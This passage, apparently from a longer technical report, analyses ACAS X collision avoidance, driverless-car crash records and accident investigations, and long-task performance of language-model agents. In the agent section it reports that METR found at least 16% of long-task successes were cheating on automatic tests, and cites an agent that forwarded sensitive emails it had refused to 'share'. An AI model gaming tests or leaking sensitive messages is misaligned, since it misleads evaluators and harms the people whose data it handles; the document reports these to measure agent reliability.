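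In the toy example, suppose two steps are left and the aircraft is equally likely to be one level above or one level below the other. The penalty for climbing is 12 if it is above and 180 if it is below, which averages 96, and descending has the same average. The penalty for waiting is 57.5 in both cases, so QMDP waits. This is right if the next reading shows the aircraft's position. If the reading shows nothing, the penalty is actually 250 for waiting, compared with 180 for climbing at once and continuing to climb.

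For the same reason, QMDP never chooses an action to gather information. This matters less for ACAS X than for the office robot, because the sensors update about once a second whatever the system advises. But some errors persist from one reading to the next, and in those cases the averaging is too optimistic.

### Other simplifications

Treating $\tau$ as a countdown leaves out the details of horizontal movement, so the table needs fewer variables. If every variable took 20 values, five would give 3.2 million states and eight would give 25.6 billion. But leaving out those details also means ACAS Xa can't turn the aircraft to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu, a version for drones, has a separate seven-variable table for turns, which *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) tries to compress.

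When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X considers each one separately and chooses the advisory whose worst result for any of them is the least bad, rather than calculating expected utility for all of them together. When two equipped aircraft meet, one chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb", and the other picks a compatible advisory. This avoids the very hard problem of planning jointly when the two aircraft have different observations, but it may miss the best pair of manoeuvres.

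The system also adds costs during flight that the designers set by hand, for example to prevent advice to descend near the ground. According to Katz and colleagues, the designers spent 15 months repeatedly adjusting the system and testing it in simulation. They didn't derive the original costs from anyone's stated preferences. ACAS X maximises expected utility in most of its calculations, but its utilities are largely numbers chosen because they produced behaviour that regulators and pilots would accept.

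### Safety and false alerts

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared an early ACAS X with TCAS in simulations of the same encounters. The table gives the number of alerts during three normal procedures, in which most alerts are unnecessary.

| Procedure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

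ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because its model of aircraft motion didn't include them. A system that models movement as random overestimates the danger from an aircraft following a planned approach.

Near collisions were 9.0% as frequent with TCAS as with no system, and 4.8% as frequent with ACAS X, so the risk was about 46% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues give the improvement as 47% in one place and 54% in another, but the 54% appears to be the share of the risk that remained.

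The system's designers produced these figures, but they did not test the system on the model they had used to design it. Some encounters were recordings of real flights, and others came from a more detailed model that the laboratory had built from radar data. How pilots respond is a bigger uncertainty. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that a system optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way can be less safe when their responses vary. According to The Air Current, the FAA has said that pilots follow only 65% of TCAS advisories to climb and 70% of those to descend.

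Flight tests can find faults but can't measure such small risks. Katz and colleagues describe two test series, with 279 scripted encounters, that revealed several problems. Even 279 encounters without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 1.1%. A later nine-month trial on flights across the United States led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracker.

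### Approved but not yet in use

RTCA, the US body that writes aviation equipment standards, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The FAA's approval rules for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, but no manufacturer had applied by September 2023, according to the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). Europe has since approved the system, but AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that nobody has deployed it there. A product manager at ACSS, which makes TCAS equipment, told AIN that he expects ACAS Xa to enter service between 2035 and 2040, because current US rules require it only on entirely new types of aircraft.

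Congress could bring that date forward. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but it doesn't advise manoeuvres at such low altitudes. Investigators concluded that ACAS Xa and a version for helicopters could have significantly reduced the risk, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

### What the operating records cannot separate

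Both systems benefit from physical limits on how quickly air and aircraft can move, and from plentiful data for estimating the current state. ACAS X predicts less than a minute ahead and corrects itself about every second. Weather forecasts extend much further, but forecasting services replace them several times a day. Forecasts also don't affect the weather, so they can't create states unfamiliar to the model, as a planner's new policy can.

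TCAS is the system with the long operating record in aviation, so that record is evidence for straight-line prediction and hand-written rules, not for expected-utility calculations. TCAS's contribution to safety is also hard to isolate. Katz and colleagues report that the risk of a mid-air collision for a passenger jet fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025, but air traffic control, radar and pilot training improved over the same period.

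Collisions are now too rare for their rate to be useful in comparing systems. At the current rate of about one per 650 million flight hours, with 75 million hours flown each year, we should expect one about every nine years. If every jet switched to ACAS X and there were no more collisions, it would take about 26 years to establish from the collision record alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. False alerts are common enough for a much quicker comparison.

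Weather services can check thousands of forecasts every day, but their records combine the effects of better observations, models and computers. When airlines grounded most of their aircraft in 2020, forecasters lost a large share of the temperature and wind readings that aircraft normally send. Forecast skill varies so much from month to month that Bruce Ingleby and colleagues found no clear drop. They did find a loss of skill when they compared the same forecasts run with and without aircraft data.

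## Driverless cars: operating records and accident reports

A driverless car faces a much wider range of situations than an aircraft system that looks less than a minute ahead, and it can't observe the intentions of the people around it. Fleets of these cars have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. After some serious failures, investigators have also published what the software calculated moment by moment.

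### From sensors to steering

Most driverless cars divide driving into stages. Perception combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of nearby objects and their positions, speeds and types, often with filters like those described earlier. Prediction estimates where each object may go next. Planning chooses a path for the car, and a fallback takes over when something goes wrong.

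The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes early driving software used in Uber's test cars. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and usually gave it a goal typical of that label. A vehicle's goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. The software predicted the object's path from its goal and earlier positions, and changed the car's plan if that path crossed the car's.

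Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, used different fallbacks depending on how serious a car's malfunction was. It graded malfunctions on five levels, according to a report it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). At the mildest level the car kept working until the end of the day, at the third it pulled over, and at the fifth it braked to a stop in its lane. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also uses remote assistance. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it requests advice from a person, who doesn't take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Requesting advice is a form of abstention, like a model not answering a question.

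### Separate parts or one network

Developers increasingly replace these stages with neural networks that they train together, from sensor readings to driving. In 2016, Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia trained a single network to turn camera images into steering commands. Tesla replaced much of the hand-written code in its driver-assistance system with such a network in 2024. (Cruise's report calls its prediction model "end-to-end", but that describes one stage, not the whole car.)

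One argument for joint training is that a list of objects omits information useful for planning. A cyclist glancing over her shoulder may be about to turn, but the planner can't use that cue if the perception system outputs only "bicycle", a position and a speed. Another argument is that separate training may penalise a perception network as much for missing a parked car far behind as for missing a child at the kerb, while joint training can weight each error by its effect on the driving.

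A driving system is easier to inspect and test when it is built from separate parts. Engineers can check perception against labelled images, give the planner a perfect list of objects to see whether it still makes mistakes, and add a rule that rejects any path through a pedestrian. If a single network turns images into steering, it is hard to find out why it steered badly.

Many designs combine separate modules with joint training. In 2023 Yihan Hu and colleagues trained modules for tracking, prediction and planning together but kept them separate so that each could be examined. Waymo has described a similar compromise, in which components exchange both learned representations and explicit lists of objects.

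Experiments haven't shown which approach drives better. Many of them score a planned path by its distance from the path a human driver took in a recording. In 2024 Zhiqi Li and colleagues found that a simple network given only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, scored about as well as elaborate systems on one popular set of recordings. Most of the recorded driving was straight ahead, so the test was a poor measure of how well a system would respond to other people.

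### Waymo's crash record

The largest record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
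|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, but these are counted regardless of fault. The count includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, and better planning can prevent only some of those.

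Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, excluding freeways. They counted the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, which is the kind of rate a fleet's own record measures.

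The human benchmark is also adjusted for how much the cars drive in each part of a city, which greatly affects the results. Waymo's injury-crash rates in Phoenix and San Francisco are similar, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 1.95 and 6.71. The reported reduction is therefore 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, a difference due mostly to the benchmarks.

Another adjustment allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The results for serious injuries aren't adjusted this way, which probably makes the human record look better than it is.

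The serious-injury figure is based on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected. Despite the small count, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 85% to 99% fewer crashes than expected. Deaths alone are too rare to compare, because the US rate of about one road death per 80 million miles would mean only three or four over Waymo's whole distance.

Waymo did all of this analysis itself and chose the comparison, but the crash reports it used are required by federal rules, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the method in a peer-reviewed journal and applies it to the first 56.7 million miles.

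The average human driver is a fairly low standard because the benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo follows the practice in police data and leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, even if the car may have contributed to them.

Waymo's record is strong evidence that its service as a whole crashes less often than human drivers do where it operates. The record can't show how much of the difference comes from better perception, cautious planning, remote helpers or the choice of streets. A dangerous fault in one part of the system could also go undetected. A prediction error that caused one serious crash per 100 million miles would have added fewer than three crashes to Waymo's count, an increase that would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

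### Uber: a pedestrian without a past

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at 39 mph hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and NTSB investigators reconstructed what it did with that information.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
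|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

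Each time the software changed its label for the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions and treated her as something that had just appeared. Those positions would have shown her moving sideways whichever label was right, and anyone walking at a normal pace crosses a lane in under three seconds. The software could have preserved that information by keeping a single track of her positions and a probability for each label. It also did not predict that pedestrians would cross unless they were near a crosswalk, so even the correct label would have helped only if it had lasted long enough to reveal her movement.

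Uber limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 m to stop, so braking had to start about 2.1 seconds before the car reached the pedestrian. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as designed, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to react. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause needless hard braking. After the delay, the software sounded an alarm and planned only a gentle slowdown, because its rules didn't allow hard braking merely to make a crash less severe.

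That rule did not count a slower impact as a benefit. At the maximum braking rate the police estimated for that road, the car needed about 21 m to stop from 43 mph, slightly less than the distance left 1.2 seconds before impact. Immediate full braking might have avoided the collision or at least made it much slower. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other. With ideal sensors, the Volvo system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

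The operator was the last fallback, and she was looking down towards her phone for most of the final six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Tracking, prediction, the braking rule and human supervision had all failed, and fixing any one of them might have saved the pedestrian. Uber later reported that newer software braked in time in a simulation of the crash, but several parts of the software had changed, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference.

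The investigation also does not show how often the tracking fault put people in danger. Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Such a count is almost useless for detecting a fault that is dangerous only when a person crosses in a particular way and the operator looks away.

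The case supports both sides of the design argument. Information was lost between two separate parts, which joint training is meant to prevent. But investigators could find the loss because the software recorded a label and a predicted path at each stage, which a single network might not have done.

### Cruise: a wrong belief and a harmful fallback

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then started again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why, and published the firm's report with some technical details removed.

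Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver probably couldn't have avoided the first impact either. But such a driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the lidar sensors, so the software had no accurate position for her. It misclassified the collision as something hitting the side of the car. The software was designed to keep the car stopped after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision like this one, which it treated as less severe. The car was already in that lane, but the software failed to detect this because a lane edge was mislabelled in its map, so the car started moving again.

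Her legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

The main error was in estimating the state, but the fallback caused further injury. If dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, a car should move after a collision only when the probability that someone is underneath is below about one in 10,000. A single best guess about where the impact occurred can't show that the probability is that low. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who analysed the accident, likewise criticises the assumption that a standard fallback such as pulling over is safe in a complicated situation (Koopman 2024).

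Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company said a car with the updated software would have stayed still in the same situation. The update fixes the car's response to this sequence of events, but that doesn't establish how the car would handle a different collision that it misjudged.

Cruise's previous record couldn't have shown whether its cars were safe. This was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, an average driver would cause about 1.7 such injuries over five million miles, and would cause none about 18% of the time. Crash rates also don't capture this kind of failure, because they measure how often a car hits people and not what it does afterwards.

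### Waymo and the school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past stopped school buses that had their lights flashing and stop arms out. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 such cases that school year, and it reported more after Waymo updated the software. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

The car's behaviour doesn't show which part was at fault. The car may have missed the stop arm, or seen it and applied the wrong rule, or stopped correctly and then judged too soon that it could go. Violations continued after an update, which suggests that the problem was hard to locate or had more than one cause. Illegally passing a stopped school bus also doesn't raise the crash rate unless the car hits someone.

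Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but their mistakes are mostly independent of one another. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake or be uncertain in the same situation, and one update can correct either problem in all of them.

### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait until someone answers.

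This worked for several hours. According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the state regulator, requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m., and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says that ordinary traffic and other causes account for some of these, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

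During the power cut, Waymo's cars could usually handle the dark traffic signals, but the system for requesting human help broke down. In a passage quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, the company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled signals.

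Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 20 helpers, and each request takes a minute to answer. On a normal day each car asks about once every 100 minutes, for reasons of its own, so about eight requests are in progress at any time. More than 20 at once would happen only about one moment in 10,000. Now suppose the power fails and every car meets a doubtful signal after five minutes of driving. The helpers can still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each car waits about 35 minutes after every five minutes of driving. Doubling the number of helpers would cut the wait to 15 minutes. Removing the queue would take more than 130 helpers. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo hasn't published its own.)

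Each request could be sensible by itself, since a short delay is worth accepting to avoid a dangerous mistake when a helper is free. But every car that joins the queue makes the others wait longer, and a car programmed to assume a fixed delay will request help too often when helpers are scarce. Stopped cars also block the road for those behind them. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if remote helpers deal with each car separately.

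Emergency services met the same bottleneck. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which lasted over two and a half hours in total, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo held up one ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline.

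The city counted 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. It warns that its staff had more urgent work than writing reports, and that it can't fully distinguish the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Comparisons of crash rates don't include harm caused by late ambulances.

Hundreds of cars had sent requests about what was in effect the same question, whether the power was out, and sharing one answer with all of them could have removed much of their uncertainty. Waymo's main remedy is to share that information by marking an area as blacked out, which it can now do. This gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert to Waymo's staff. These changes should help with the next power cut if someone identifies it quickly. An earthquake or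 a failed phone network could make the cars uncertain for other reasons, and might also cut them off from the people who answer their requests.

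## Language-model agents on long tasks

Researchers can count how often a language-model agent succeeds, but they have to infer why it fails, because the agent is usually a single network without separate stages to inspect. Driverless-car software does have such stages, and after a crash investigators can often check what each one calculated.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the agent succeeds with probability $p^n$. Raising reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

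Real agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If the agent repairs a fraction $r$ of them, its chance of success becomes

$$\big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $r = 0.9$, the probability of success over 100 steps is again 90%, so repairing nine in ten mistakes has the same effect as making only a tenth as many mistakes.

Catching mistakes early also saves work. Suppose a perfect test shows whether the work so far is right. If the 99% agent tests only at the end and starts again after a failure, with up to five attempts, it has a 90% chance of success and takes 245 steps on average. If it tests after every ten steps, with up to two attempts at each block, it has a 91% chance and takes about 110 steps.

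An agent can recover from a mistake only if it can detect the mistake and undo it, and it can't undo deleting the only backup. One mistake may also make others more likely. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the facts for a long, simple calculation, so that they only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when the record of earlier steps already contained some. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before each answer reduced it.

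### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the main measure that METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses for agents on long tasks. It is the time people typically need for tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete, so the time horizon measures difficulty rather than how long an agent can work alone.

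METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task and averages their successful times. An agent then tries each task about six times, and METR fits a curve that depends only on the human time $t$:

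$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the same curve passes through 80%, is $h/4^{1/\beta}$.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentator's page, lists the values in METR's data file on 6 October 2026. The last column shows what the 80% horizon would be if agents had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task.

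| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 49 min | 95 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 54 min | 110 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 66 min | 114 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 90 min | 124 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 70 min | 232 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 186 min | 336 min |

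The list contains no newer leading model. On METR's current fit, the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth up to 2025 mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, which is consistent with the arithmetic of repairing errors. The values apply only to this kind of work. METR (2026), a note on the measure's limits, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight.

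### Why a constant failure rate doesn't fit

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, the success rate would halve with every additional 4 hours 49 minutes of task length, and would be 80% at 0.32 of that length, or about 93 minutes.

One reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in the original measurements. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 20 minutes on half of its tasks and 20 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each half. Its average success rate is then 80% on 14-minute tasks and 50%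 on 87-minute tasks. Its overall 50% horizon is therefore about six times its 80% horizon, which is also the current ratio for Opus 4.5. If the failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, the ratio would be about three.

The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve, which has only two parameters, so METR can't estimate the 80% horizon independently of the 50% one. A later analysis, METR (2026), shows that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. When METR's statistician changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the better results nearly doubled the 80% horizon but lowered the 50% horizon, the headline number, from 12 hours to 9.

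The fitting program also contained a mistake that made every curve too shallow. METR corrected it in March 2026, after moving to a larger set of tasks, and the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is now 49 minutes instead of 27. Errors in the human completion times probably also lower the 80% horizons, because some tasks that METR lists as short actually take people a long time. The statistician roughly estimates that correcting these errors would raise the horizons by 20%, though the effect could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

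### Where the measurements run out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR (2026) had timed people on five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more when it introduced this set, and had estimated the times for the rest.

With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public reduces the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few public optimisation problems. (Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them.) Earlier results also depended on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025.

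Agents can also pass a task's automatic test without doing the task. METR found that at least 16% of the successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

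### How long tasks fail

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in stages and classified the failures of agents running on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025. The agents used websites, an operating system's command line, databases, and a simulated pair of robot arms. For the website and command-line tasks, the researchers started with tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved in a first run, then inserted necessary steps or joined several tasks together.

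Success rates fell abruptly as tasks got longer in all four environments. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks and 41%, 26% and 7% on progressively longer ones. If each subtask independently had a 93% chance of success, the overall rate would fall to 41% only after about 12 subtasks, yet Wang and colleagues describe agents that fail completely once a task needs three steps in sequence. The robot agent also couldn't correct mistakes, because it wrote its whole plan before the arms moved.

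The table gives an example of each of the seven failure categories and matches it, roughly, to a part of an expected-utility agent.

| Category | Example | Closest part |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Acting as if a page had loaded when it hadn't | State estimation |
| Memory limitation | Losing observations when the record gets too long | State estimation |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Breaking an early instruction that is still in the record | State estimation or utilities |
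| History error accumulation | Building on a command that failed unnoticed | State estimation, then compounding error |
| False assumption | Inventing a database column without checking | Uncertainty |
| Planning error | Deleting a backup before copying the data | Search or outcome prediction |
| Instruction | Changing all files when told to leave some alone | Utilities |

None of the categories is specific to outcome prediction. When an agent wrongly predicts what a command will do, the mistake is probably counted as a planning error or a false assumption.

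A language model read the failed runs and assigned the categories.

| Environment | Failed runs | Planning errors | Next largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | – |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% | False assumption, 7.5% |
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% | Environment, 11.3% |
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instruction, 25.9% |

The robot figure follows largely from the set-up, because an agent that only writes a plan and sees nothing afterwards can hardly fail at anything except planning. The mix of failures also depends on the model. On command-line tasks, planning errors and memory limitations made up 82% of GPT-5-mini's failures, while environment and instruction errors made up 68% of Claude's.

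Wang and colleagues conclude that forgetting is one of the main bottlenecks, but their counts don't support this. Catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together account for 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. History error accumulation, the category closest to the arithmetic of many steps, accounts for 0.1% of the command-line failures and none elsewhere. (One caption attributes the same counts to two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there is some doubt even about which models produced them.)

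The labels are only moderately reliable. Two experts labelled the same 40 failures, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they would agree 30% of the time by chance, this score means they disagreed on about a quarter of the cases. The language model's agreement with one human was higher, at 0.84, but it may have learned that person's labelling habits. Forty cases are also too few to check the rare categories. In two of the paper's example excerpts, an agent reads the total of a cancelled order and then leaves the page without reporting it, but the paper attributes one failure to an early navigation mistake that persisted and the other to lost memory.

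### Agents at work

Most records of agents doing real work come from the companies that sell the models. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that over half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

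Agents have done better when they could check their own work. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described a project in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The compiler could build the Linux operating system. Carlini stressed that the project depended heavily on nearly perfect tests, and he could compare the results with those of an established compiler. He reported that new features and fixes still often broke parts that had worked before.

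There is no such test for running a shop. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, and it lost money, partly because it gave discounts and sold goods below cost. In December of that year, Anthropic reported that a later version had mostly stopped losing money. It attributed much of the improvement to better tools and to a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This is also the company's own account, and several things changed at once.

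Wang and colleagues compare their failure categories with incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues' 2026 study of agents with access to email. One agent refused to "share" sensitive messages but agreed to "forward" them. Two others relayed messages to each other without end. These incidents show that such failures occur outside benchmarks, but not how often. Wang and colleagues call one of their examples a "conceptual illustration".

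### One failure, several explanations

In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a robot arm picks up a cube and then, still holding it, tries to grasp a second one. The agent may have lost track of the first cube (a state-estimation error), expected the gripper to hold both (an outcome-prediction error), or never considered putting the first cube down (a search error). The commands are the same in all three cases, so they don't identify the error. The reasoning an agent writes beforehand may favour one explanation, but the experiments on stated beliefs found that a model's actions can be inconsistent with its written statements.

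Researchers can get better evidence of why an agent failed by changing one thing and running the task again. If the agent succeeds after a reminder that the gripper is full, missing information was probably part of the cause. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan and still found mistakes, which bad planning could not explain. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business from 2025, agents forgot orders and misread delivery dates. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point at which the models' memory filled up, which counts against full memory as the cause.

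Even when an intervention prevents a failure, it doesn't show which component was at fault, because the same network processes the intervention, estimates the state, predicts outcomes and plans. Telling the agent that the gripper is full might correct its estimate of the state, or it might prompt a better plan from an estimate that was already right. Stating the rule that the gripper holds one cube, or asking the agent to check its plan, might have prevented the same failure. The person labeling the failure therefore has to use judgment to assign it to a single category.
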